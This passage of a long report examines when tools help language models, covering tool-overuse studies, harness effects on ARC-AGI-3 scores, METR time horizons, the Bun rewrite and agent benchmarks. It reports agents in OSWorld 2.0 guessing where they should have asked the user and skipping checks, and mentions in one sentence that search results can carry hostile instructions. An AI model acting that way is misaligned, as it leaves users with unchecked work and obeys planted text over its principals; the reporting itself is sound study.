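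In about half of the 585 failures with the working calculator, the model had made too few successful calls to finish the calculation. In another 93, the calculator had returned the right answer but the model gave a different one. A calculator that returned the correct final answer to the whole problem, regardless of the input, raised accuracy only to 82.2%, still below plain reasoning.

The working calculator hurt two Qwen3 models even more, lowering the score of the 32-billion-weight version by 15.6 points and that of the 4-billion-weight version by 33.4. None of the three models was a frontier model in 2026, and all of them solved at least 85% of the problems without help. *TIDE-Bench*, described in the previous section, found only a slight average fall on similar problems, so losses of 14 points or more are probably due largely to this particular setup.

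On HotpotQA's multi-article questions, tools lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.5 points. GPT-4.1-mini scored 87.1% with plain reasoning and 86.4% with tools for searching and reading sentences. With the tools, it missed 90 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 79 it had previously missed, a difference that could be due to chance. All the conditions used the same passages, so the tools could add few new facts.

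### Easy problems and hard ones

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, asked whether the harm depends on how hard a problem is for the model. They had 16 models answer each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K eight times without tools and eight times with the option of running Python. They classed a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it in at least four of the eight attempts without tools, and as hard otherwise.

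The researchers accessed six of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, through an API. When Python was available, the average accuracy of these six fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on easy problems but rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on hard ones. The accuracy of the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B fell on both, from 88.6% to 39.4% on easy problems and from 23.2% to 8.9% on hard ones.

The comparison has a statistical flaw. Zeng and colleagues appear to have used the same tool-free attempts to sort the problems and to set the baseline. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving some problem. About 64% of the time, it will get at least four of eight attempts right, and the problem will count as easy, with an average baseline of 61%. Otherwise the problem will count as hard, with an average baseline of 31%. Eight new attempts would average 50% either way, so even without a tool, the model would seem to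 get 11 points worse if the problem had counted as easy and 19 points better if it had counted as hard. This is regression to the mean, and it accounts for part of both changes in the experiment.

Recombining the two groups removes the effect, because problems are no longer selected by score. Over the whole test, five of the six API models still lost between 2 and 10 points. The sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5, rose from 36% to 70%, but 36% on grade-school problems is implausibly low for such a model, so something probably went wrong in its tool-free test. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 77% to 34%.

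Some of the loss probably came from the change of prompt, or the mere presence of the tool, rather than from the calls themselves. GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points on easy problems but made only about one call for every ten of them. For the calls alone to explain this, more than four in ten calls would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Zeng and colleagues also ran a cleaner test. They measured how often a model solved each problem in 1,024 attempts without tools, with an error of at most about 1.6 percentage points, and compared that with separate attempts using Python. Python helped Qwen3-8B most on problems the model solved 20% to 40% of the time without tools, and began to hurt on problems the model solved more than about 80% of the time. For ReTool-32B, which was already trained with Python, the harm began at about 90%.

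The better a model performs without a tool, the less the tool can improve its score. If the model scores s without the tool and the maximum is 1, the tool can add at most 1 − s. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the model's need for a tool limiting the tool's benefit. For example, if a model solves a problem 95% of the time without a tool, the tool can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points but could lower it by up to 95.

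A model that needs a tool may still not benefit from it, though. Wu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B a calculator for GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers. The model chose to use it on 97% of the problems and got 2% of them right. When the researchers kept its calculator attempts for only 20% of the problems and used its tool-free answers for the rest, it scored 14%. Since a weak model may lack the skill to use a tool and a strong one may not need it, the largest gains should go to models that can use the tool but can't yet solve the problems reliably without it.

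### Why models call tools they don't need

Tool overuse means calling a tool when the model could have answered correctly without it, or when the result adds nothing. In Zeng and colleagues' main test, the API models called Python almost as often on easy problems (0.53 calls on average) as on hard ones (0.58).

One explanation the researchers propose is that models misjudge which problems they can solve without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls per problem on problems that it solved without tools more than 90% of the time. In the main test it made only 0.56 calls per easy problem, so the number depends on the setup. To correct the misjudgment, the researchers collected pairs of attempts at the same problem, one with few calls and one with many, and trained the model to prefer the one with fewer. Qwen3-8B then made 23% fewer calls and its accuracy rose by 1 point, while ReTool-32B made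 83% fewer calls and its accuracy rose by 3 points.

This shows that many of the calls were unnecessary, but not why the models made them. The training directly rewarded making fewer calls, so the number of calls would fall whether or not the models had misjudged anything. A model may also call a tool simply because nothing in its training discouraged it.

That is Zeng and colleagues' second explanation. Let P_tool and P_alone be the chances of a correct answer with and without a call, R the reward for a correct answer, and C_tool and C_alone the costs. With λ as the weight on cost, a call is worthwhile if

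P_tool − P_alone > (λ / R)(C_tool − C_alone).

Training that rewards only the final answer puts no penalty on tool calls (λ = 0), so a call is justified even if it adds only one correct answer in 10,000 attempts. In one training run of a Qwen2.5 model with about 7 billion weights, rounds of tool use rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem.

The researchers then continued training with a small penalty that subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer. Across GSM8K and two years of the AIME, the 7-billion-weight model's average number of rounds fell from 5.1 to 1.7. Its accuracy barely changed on GSM8K and AIME 2025 but fell from 40.0% to 35.8% on AIME 2024. A 32-billion-weight model made about 61% fewer calls with little overall change in accuracy.

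The lack of a penalty for tool calls explains wasteful calls better than harmful ones. Even a reward for the final answer alone should discourage calls that make a correct answer less likely. Harmful calls are more likely to come from the model's misjudgement, or from tasks and prompts unlike those in training.

Wasteful tool calls add computation and delay even when the answer is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pause for a tool can cause a server to discard its stored work on the text so far and then process the whole context again. If this happens in each of ten rounds, and each round adds 2,000 tokens, the server processes 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 20,000 = 110,000 tokens for a context that ends up at 20,000. Generating new text also gets slower as the context grows.

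Su and colleagues found that many models worked out a long solution in text and then called a tool only to confirm it. The check can catch an error, but the long solution stays in the context and increases the compute needed for every later step. Runs that used more compute also tended to be less accurate. But hard problems both take longer and go wrong more often, so this does not show that extra calls cause errors.

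### Knowing when to call

One possible remedy is to tell the model to use its tools less. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with six open models on 2,250 tasks. The models could usually do the easy tasks without tools, but almost never the hard ones. Without special instructions, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on the 750 easy tasks.

Asking the models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly reduced calls, including useful ones. On average, the models made 0.55 fewer calls per easy task and lost 6.3 points of accuracy. On hard tasks, they made 0.35 fewer calls per task but lost 11.1 points. They therefore lost nearly three times as much accuracy per avoided call on hard tasks as on easy ones.

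Asking the model to reason first about whether it needed a tool helped somewhat on easy tasks but still led it to skip necessary calls on hard ones. With this instruction, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it often wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call.

Sun and colleagues got better results with a simple classifier based on the model's internal activations just before it began to answer. They trained the classifier on 900 other tasks to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The harness then started the model's response with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question." Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

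The paper's title claims more than this evidence shows. The classifier shows that the model's internal numbers contain information about which tasks it will fail, but not that the model uses that information. Many of the hard tasks also had obvious signs of difficulty, such as numbers in the trillions, which a classifier could pick up without detecting any judgement by the model about its own abilities.

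With web search, too few calls can be as much of a problem as too many. Wu and colleagues asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and other entities taken from real chat logs, and had another language model check the factual claims. Four of the seven show how much the models differed:

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself (share of questions searched) | Best choice in hindsight |
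|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |

Mistral's model never searched and so missed a gain of 0.13. GPT-OSS-120B searched on 30% of the questions and did worse than when the researchers made it search every time. Forced search improved 44% of its weaker answers but made 32% of its best answers worse. Some of this is again regression to the mean, because the researchers grouped the answers by their scores without search. Search results can also do harm by carrying hostile instructions, which a later section covers.

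The last column sets too high a target because it uses the higher of the two answers' scores for each question, which includes gains from lucky answers. GPT-5.5 probably could not reach 0.94 just by choosing better when to search.

Wu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the internal numbers of the six open models. These predicted whether a model needed help better than most of the models' own statements did. But they could not reliably predict whether a call would improve the answer, which also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it. On GSM-Hard, using a classifier to call the calculator whenever Mistral's model seemed to need help raised the share of problems with a call from 5% to 43% but lowered accuracy from 51% to 43%. Choosing a suitable tool, the skill in premise 2, therefore takes more than recognising that a problem is hard.

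### Which gains should shrink as models improve?

Premise 1 was that models lack things simple tools supply. How long that stays true depends on what the tool supplies. Sun and colleagues' tasks cover three things models need help with: calculations too large to do reliably, facts the model does not know, and procedures too long to follow without a mistake.

As models improve, tools should help less with calculations and procedures of a fixed size. Most of the models in the 2026 studies already solve short word problems without a calculator, and better models will presumably also trace longer programs without running them. There will still be a limit, because a program can always run more steps than a model has room to write. Tools may also still use less compute, even for calculations that the model can do alone.

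As models store more well-known facts, they should also gain less from searching for them. In Wu and colleagues' test, searching every time added 0.15 to GPT-OSS-120B's score but only 0.01 to GPT-5.5's. The models differ in many ways and used different harnesses, so the comparison is only weak evidence of a trend.

Even a better model cannot know this morning's news or what is in a company's private database. Sun and colleagues simulated such information with invented people, events and codes, which no training data could contain. A model might guess some private facts from context, but it would have to look them up to be sure.

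For tasks that change something in the world, a tool can be more useful to a better model. Without a payment tool, a model can't complete any refunds, however well it reasons. If a weak model with the tool issues 30 of 100 refunds correctly and a stronger one issues 90, the gain from the tool grows from 30 refunds to 90. A grade-school mathematics test cannot measure this gain, because the model can write the whole answer without a tool.

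## Does the gain belong to the model, the tool or the software that joins them?

The number of refunds an agent issues correctly depends on the model, the payment tool and the harness, which is the software that joins them. If the harness drops the order number from the context too early, even a strong model may refund the wrong purchase. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott argues that people should distinguish a language model from software that contains one. He defines the model as only the network and the steps that turn text into tokens and predict the next token. Adding a calculator or a search engine makes it part of a larger system.

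His practical example is someone who reads that language models do arithmetic well, when the result came from a model with a calculator. If they build a mathematics tutor on a model without one, it will get sums wrong. The distinction also affects scientific conclusions. Some researchers think that exposure to language is enough to learn to reason about other people's beliefs. A bare model that passed tests of this skill would support them, but a model that passed only with a separate memory program would suggest that language alone is not enough.

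Schneier and Sanders wrote about an AI that can operate simple tools, where "AI" could mean the model or the whole system. Reading (c), that the gain from a tool is disproportionate, can be true of the system whichever part produces the gain. Premise 2 is more specific, because under premise 2 the model itself chooses and combines the tools. If the harness does most of the choosing and combining, a high score is poor evidence for premise 2.

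### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score for each level compares the number of moves with a human baseline and squares the ratio, so a model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%. In September 2026, the nonprofit that publishes the test ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on games it does not release to the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for each setting of reasoning effort:

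| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

ARC Prize does not give models code execution or web search in its tests by default. The two harnesses differed in what they kept from one move to the next. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. For example, if it worked out on its tenth move that stepping on a grey tile opens a door but left this out of its notes, it might have to work it out again on the eleventh. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves. It also used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

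The best scores, 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, come from different effort settings, but at maximum effort the gap is still 35.9 points. The adapter runs cost $17,332 to $23,457 each and the standard runs $26,098 to $49,791, so a bigger budget can't explain the gap. ARC Prize reports no test of either change alone, which makes it harder to tell which of the two mattered. With effort set to "none", Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. ARC Prize also ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain why low effort did worse than none in the standard harness.

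ARC Prize now reports both scores and treats them as measures of different things. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter score measures how well a model does with the context management its own developer designed. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and goals that the real world lacks.

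OpenAI had criticised the standard harness two months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, had scored 7.8% on the unpublished games, and OpenAI read some of its attempts to find out why. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% in that harness and 38.3% with preserved reasoning and compaction. It also produced about a sixth as many output tokens with those two settings enabled.

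OpenAI concludes that the low score came largely from the settings, since it trains its models and runs its own products with both features on. This is somewhat persuasive, because a test under unfamiliar conditions can underestimate a model. But the same reasoning would justify almost any harness that a developer had used in training, and then each developer's models would face a different test. According to the technology news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it excludes provider-specific settings from official scoring to keep comparisons fair.

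When OpenAI launched Astra, it listed the 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. It disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run with two settings changed. The other two scores came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

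### From special commands to a command line

A harness can also change how a tool appears to the model. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, repair real programs and varied only the interface. Their interface had commands for searching files, viewing 100 lines at a time and replacing a range of lines, and it rejected edits with syntax errors. On 300 tasks, the model solved 18.0% with this interface and 11.0% with an ordinary command line.

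A command line can do everything that the special commands did, so the extra seven points came from making the tool easier to use. Some interfaces lowered the score. When a search command showed matches one at a time, the model tended to page through all of them and scored 12.0%, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search command.

Later models no longer needed special commands to do well at this work. The same research group later released mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and by late 2025 the best models were solving more than 70% of tasks with it. That score comes from a different selection of tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier one.

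ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox where the model could run its own code. Astra wrote programs for each game, including ones to read the board, search for moves and plan ahead. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. This is good evidence for premise 2, because PRO-LONG provided the sandbox but Astra wrote the game-specific programs. Access to code was not enough for earlier agents. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a May 2026 run by OpenClaw, a harness with memory and code execution, that scored only 5.2% on the public games.

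Companies that make harnesses report large gains with Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% in the official test. Strands Agents says its open-source harness raised the model's score to 99.95%, and according to TNW, Nvidia built a harness in which the same model cleared every level. Outside developers can normally use only the public games, while the official score comes from unpublished ones, so part of these differences may come from the games rather than the harnesses.

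### One harness, several models

Testers can also keep the harness fixed and change the model. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, from The Decoder, reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's standard harness, while Anthropic's Fable-class models scored about 20% and Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning.

Another possible explanation is that Opus 5's training included similar puzzles, since Anthropic developed it after ARC Prize had published the format of the games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 did about as well as Fable 5. A shared harness can also suit one model better than another. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

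Even a perfectly neutral harness would not reveal how much of a combined gain to credit to the model. Suppose a company replaces both its model and its harness, and the share of tasks its agent completes rises from 10% to 90%. These invented scores show what happens when it changes only one of them:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 30% |
| New model | 20% | 90% |

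If the company changes the model first, the score rises by 10 points, and the new harness then adds 70. If it changes the harness first, the score rises by 20 points, and the new model then adds 60. The model's share of the 80-point gain is either 10 or 60 points, depending on the order. The interaction effect, defined earlier, is 90 − 20 − 30 + 10 = 50 points, and all of it is counted toward whichever part is changed second. Without an interaction, the final score would be 40%, and the model would add 10 points and the harness 20 in either order.

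Averaging the two orders gives the model 35 points and the harness 45. This is the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint gain. It splits the interaction equally, which is reasonable for sharing a bonus, but the company can't use it to predict what either part would do elsewhere. The result depends on both contributions at once, as with Lewontin's bricklayer and mortar mixer.

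The effect of Astra's reasoning effort depended on whether it used the standard harness or the adapter. In the standard harness, raising effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points. In the adapter it added only 1.9, mainly because the score was already close to 100%. Someone who used only the adapter might think that reasoning effort hardly matters in these games.

Scores rise by 92.1 points from Sol in the standard harness to Astra in the adapter. If we change the model first, the new model adds 54.9 points and the new harness adds 37.2. To calculate the split with the harness changed first, we need Sol's score in the adapter on the same games. OpenAI's figure of 38.3% is for the public games. If Sol scored the same on the unpublished ones, the new harness would add 30.5 points and the new model 61.6. On that assumption, the new model accounts for more than half of the rise in either order.

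### When the harness contains the skill

We can learn more from what a harness contains than from its score. Jon Dron observes in *Just a metatool* that a tool can combine its maker's skill with its user's. A writer needs less skill to use a fountain pen than a quill. A dishwasher's design replaces almost all of the user's skill at washing.

ARC Prize's entry on the community leaderboard, described as "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness", scored 95.3% on the public games. Most of the credit for that score should go to the people who wrote the harness. A program that replayed a human player's moves could score well without any language model.

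The Provider Adapter, by contrast, uses features that OpenAI offers to any developer for any task. OpenAI says these features do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The adapter contains no strategy for the games, so Astra had to work out the rules itself, but it used what it learned much better when the harness preserved more of its work.

Many harnesses fall somewhere between these two. In early tests for ARC Prize, researchers looked at a few of the public games while developing general harnesses. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0% on a different game. Swapping in a much weaker model would help to show how much of the skill is in the harness. If the score hardly fell, most of the skill would be there.

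### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers raised a similar problem about people. Inga hears about a museum exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has a very poor memory, so he writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook and walks there too.

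Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They conclude that the address was among his beliefs even before he looked it up, and that the notebook is part of his mind. Anyone who disagrees has to name a relevant difference between the two cases. Trott explains that the risk of Otto losing or misreading the notebook is not enough, since ordinary memory is unreliable too.

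They do not count everything a person uses as part of the mind. Otto always has the notebook with him, consults it easily, trusts it without checking, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. By those standards, the reasoning that the adapter preserved for Astra is a good candidate for part of the player, because Astra had produced it and it was available on every move, while a web page that an agent opens once is a poor one.

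A result from Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, resembles Otto's case, except that another model wrote the notes. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on ARC-AGI-3 games by itself and 96.42 when it started with notes from GPT-5.6, which also cut its output tokens per game to a third. The higher score shows that Gemini could play well with the notes, but it is little evidence that Gemini could have discovered as much about the games unaided.

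The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the conclusion about Otto. In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work, they argue that being coupled to a process does not make a thing part of that process. A mathematician may need a pencil to get through a long calculation, but nobody concludes that the pencil is thinking. The marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them, whereas Adams and Aizawa hold that genuine thoughts need no such agreement to have meaning. They accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond the skull, but deny that notebooks and pencils extend it.

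Clark has replied that his argument depends on the notebook's role in Otto's life, not on coupling alone. This reply answers the pencil example better than it answers the point about meaning.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, a model and a memory it constantly relies on can form a single system, and the capability belongs to that system. On Adams and Aizawa's view, the calculator does the arithmetic and the model only operates it, even if neither could finish the task alone. Both sides would count the same number of solved problems, so their disagreement affects what anyone can infer about the model from that number but does not affect reading (c).

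Both arguments also start with a person who has a mind, and it is disputed whether a language model has beliefs. Trott prefers to ask which components belong to the cognitive system that produced a particular result, which doesn't require the system to be conscious. For a question answered by web search, he would include the model, its calls and the pages it opened, but not the rest of the internet.

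### What a score describes

Trott's approach is enough for measurement. A benchmark score is the result of a particular combination, which we can write as

V(m, t, h, b),

where m is the model, t the set of tools, h the harness and b the budget. "Astra scored 99.9%" gives only m. To find out what a tool adds, a tester has to change t and keep the other three the same. Several of the experiments in earlier sections changed something else as well, such as the training in Lin and Xu's comparison or the token limit in *TIDE-Bench*.

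The scores in OpenAI's launch table are each model's best at any effort setting, so models in the same row may have used very different amounts of computation. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more. A strict limit could have changed the scores in both harnesses, probably more in the standard one, where the runs cost more.

The right combination to test depends on what someone wants to know. A company choosing an agent should test it in the harness it plans to use. A researcher comparing two models needs to run both in the same harness, and preferably in several, in case one harness suits one model better. Someone who wants to know the most a model could do should look for the best harness available, since a low score may only mean that the harness was poor.

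The human players who set the baseline for ARC-AGI-3 had no code interpreter or scratch pad. In PRO-LONG, Astra had a sandbox and wrote its own software for each game. ARC Prize therefore describes the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. For a fair comparison with that combination, testers would have to give the human players a computer too.

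## What have tool-using agents done on long tasks and outside tests?

A chatbot without tools cannot edit a company's code or submit a form on a website, so results on such work measure what a model, its tools and its harness achieve together, not how much each part contributed. These results can support premise 3, that agents complete tasks a model could not complete alone. They also show whether the broad gains in reading (c) extend beyond short problems with one right answer.

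### How long a task can an agent complete?

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

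For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to try them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time and p the agent's chance of success, the curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ),

where b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half, so H is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 0.8.

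A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Those two points put b at about 0.8, so the model should complete about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Extending the curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them accurately.

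A model's success rate also varies widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which kind of task they have can therefore predict the outcome much better than the horizon suggests.

According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), 50% horizons have grown from two seconds for GPT-2 to about two hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon The Decoder reported as at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A horizon longer than most of the tasks depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

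METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. It attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A command line does much the same in 2026 as it did in 2019, so most of the growth must come from better models and harnesses. This fits premise 2 but makes it harder to credit the simple tool for the growth.

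Two reanalyses from late 2026 suggest the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6's anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

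The other reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), found that equal multiples of the horizon do not represent equal progress. It used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

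### Benchmarks and everyday work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can check the results. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by an employee who already knows the project. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

In November 2026, METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that models' capabilities in AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. One task was to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

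Success rates from inside AI companies are lower than the time horizons might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. By task type, the rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are OpenAI's own estimates, but it sells agents and so has little reason to understate their success.

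On this work, OpenAI's agents still succeeded less than half the time on tasks that take people two to four hours, months after an older Anthropic model reached a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. The writer Ramez Naam thinks this difference discredits many forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that real work is far messier than benchmark tasks and that the gap between forecasts and company data is widening. The comparison is rough because the tasks, models and estimates of human time all differ, and OpenAI's success rates did rise quickly. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of an employee's work.

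In a small test reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

The strongest single result is the translation of Bun from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, in which programmers manage memory by hand, and small mistakes caused leaks and crashes. Rust rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run. In May 2026, agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, with Sumner supervising.

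In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes preparing for the rewrite by spending about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the original language should map to Rust. He had agents write down the rules, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

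The full run went wrong within about two minutes because agents sharing a folder disrupted one another's unsaved work. Sumner had Claude change the instructions to ban the commands responsible, then divided the work among four separate copies of the project. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first translation took about two days, and none of it compiled. The agents then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours and worked through the failing tests.

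Those tests made the project possible because they did not depend on the language Bun was written in and could check both versions. The suite had 60,624 tests on Linux, with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the translation only after every test had passed on every platform, without skipping or deleting any. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of the original code, and thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

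The tests missed some bugs. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the translation and broke afterwards, all since fixed. In one, the agents had copied a line almost word for word into a Rust check that disappears from the finished product. A feature depended on that line, so it worked in the developers' version but failed for users. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

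Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account is also good publicity for the model. But outsiders can check some of it. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which is evidence that Anthropic was already shipping the new Bun to customers.

The project is strong evidence that agents can work at a large scale, but weaker evidence that they can exercise independent judgement. The agents had the old program as an exact specification of what the new one had to do. Sumner made the main decisions, including translating everything at once and keeping the original structure. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and had Claude repair the process when it produced bad code, so part of the skill came from the harness and from Sumner's adjustments to it.

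### Expense claims and research papers

Agents did much worse on office work with no visible test. In June 2026, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* introduced 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, compare bank and email records, respond to a new message that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task.

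The best system at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. It scored 83.5% on the improved version of the older OSWorld test, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. Each task in the new test has about 27 checkpoints, and Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the credit for them. If completed tasks earned full credit, it averaged about 43% on the rest. The completion rate is probably closer to the agent's practical value, since a half-finished expense claim may be worth very little to an employer.

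*OSWorld 2.0* reports that the agents could click, type and write code well enough but could not keep a consistent picture of the whole task. They lost track of constraints, overlooked information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. They spent less than 7% of their budget on finding and repairing their own errors.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work that is even harder to check. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not look up the answers, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the model, separate credits for experiments, and a computer with full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading AI conference.

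The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. People had to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

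The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, often close to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

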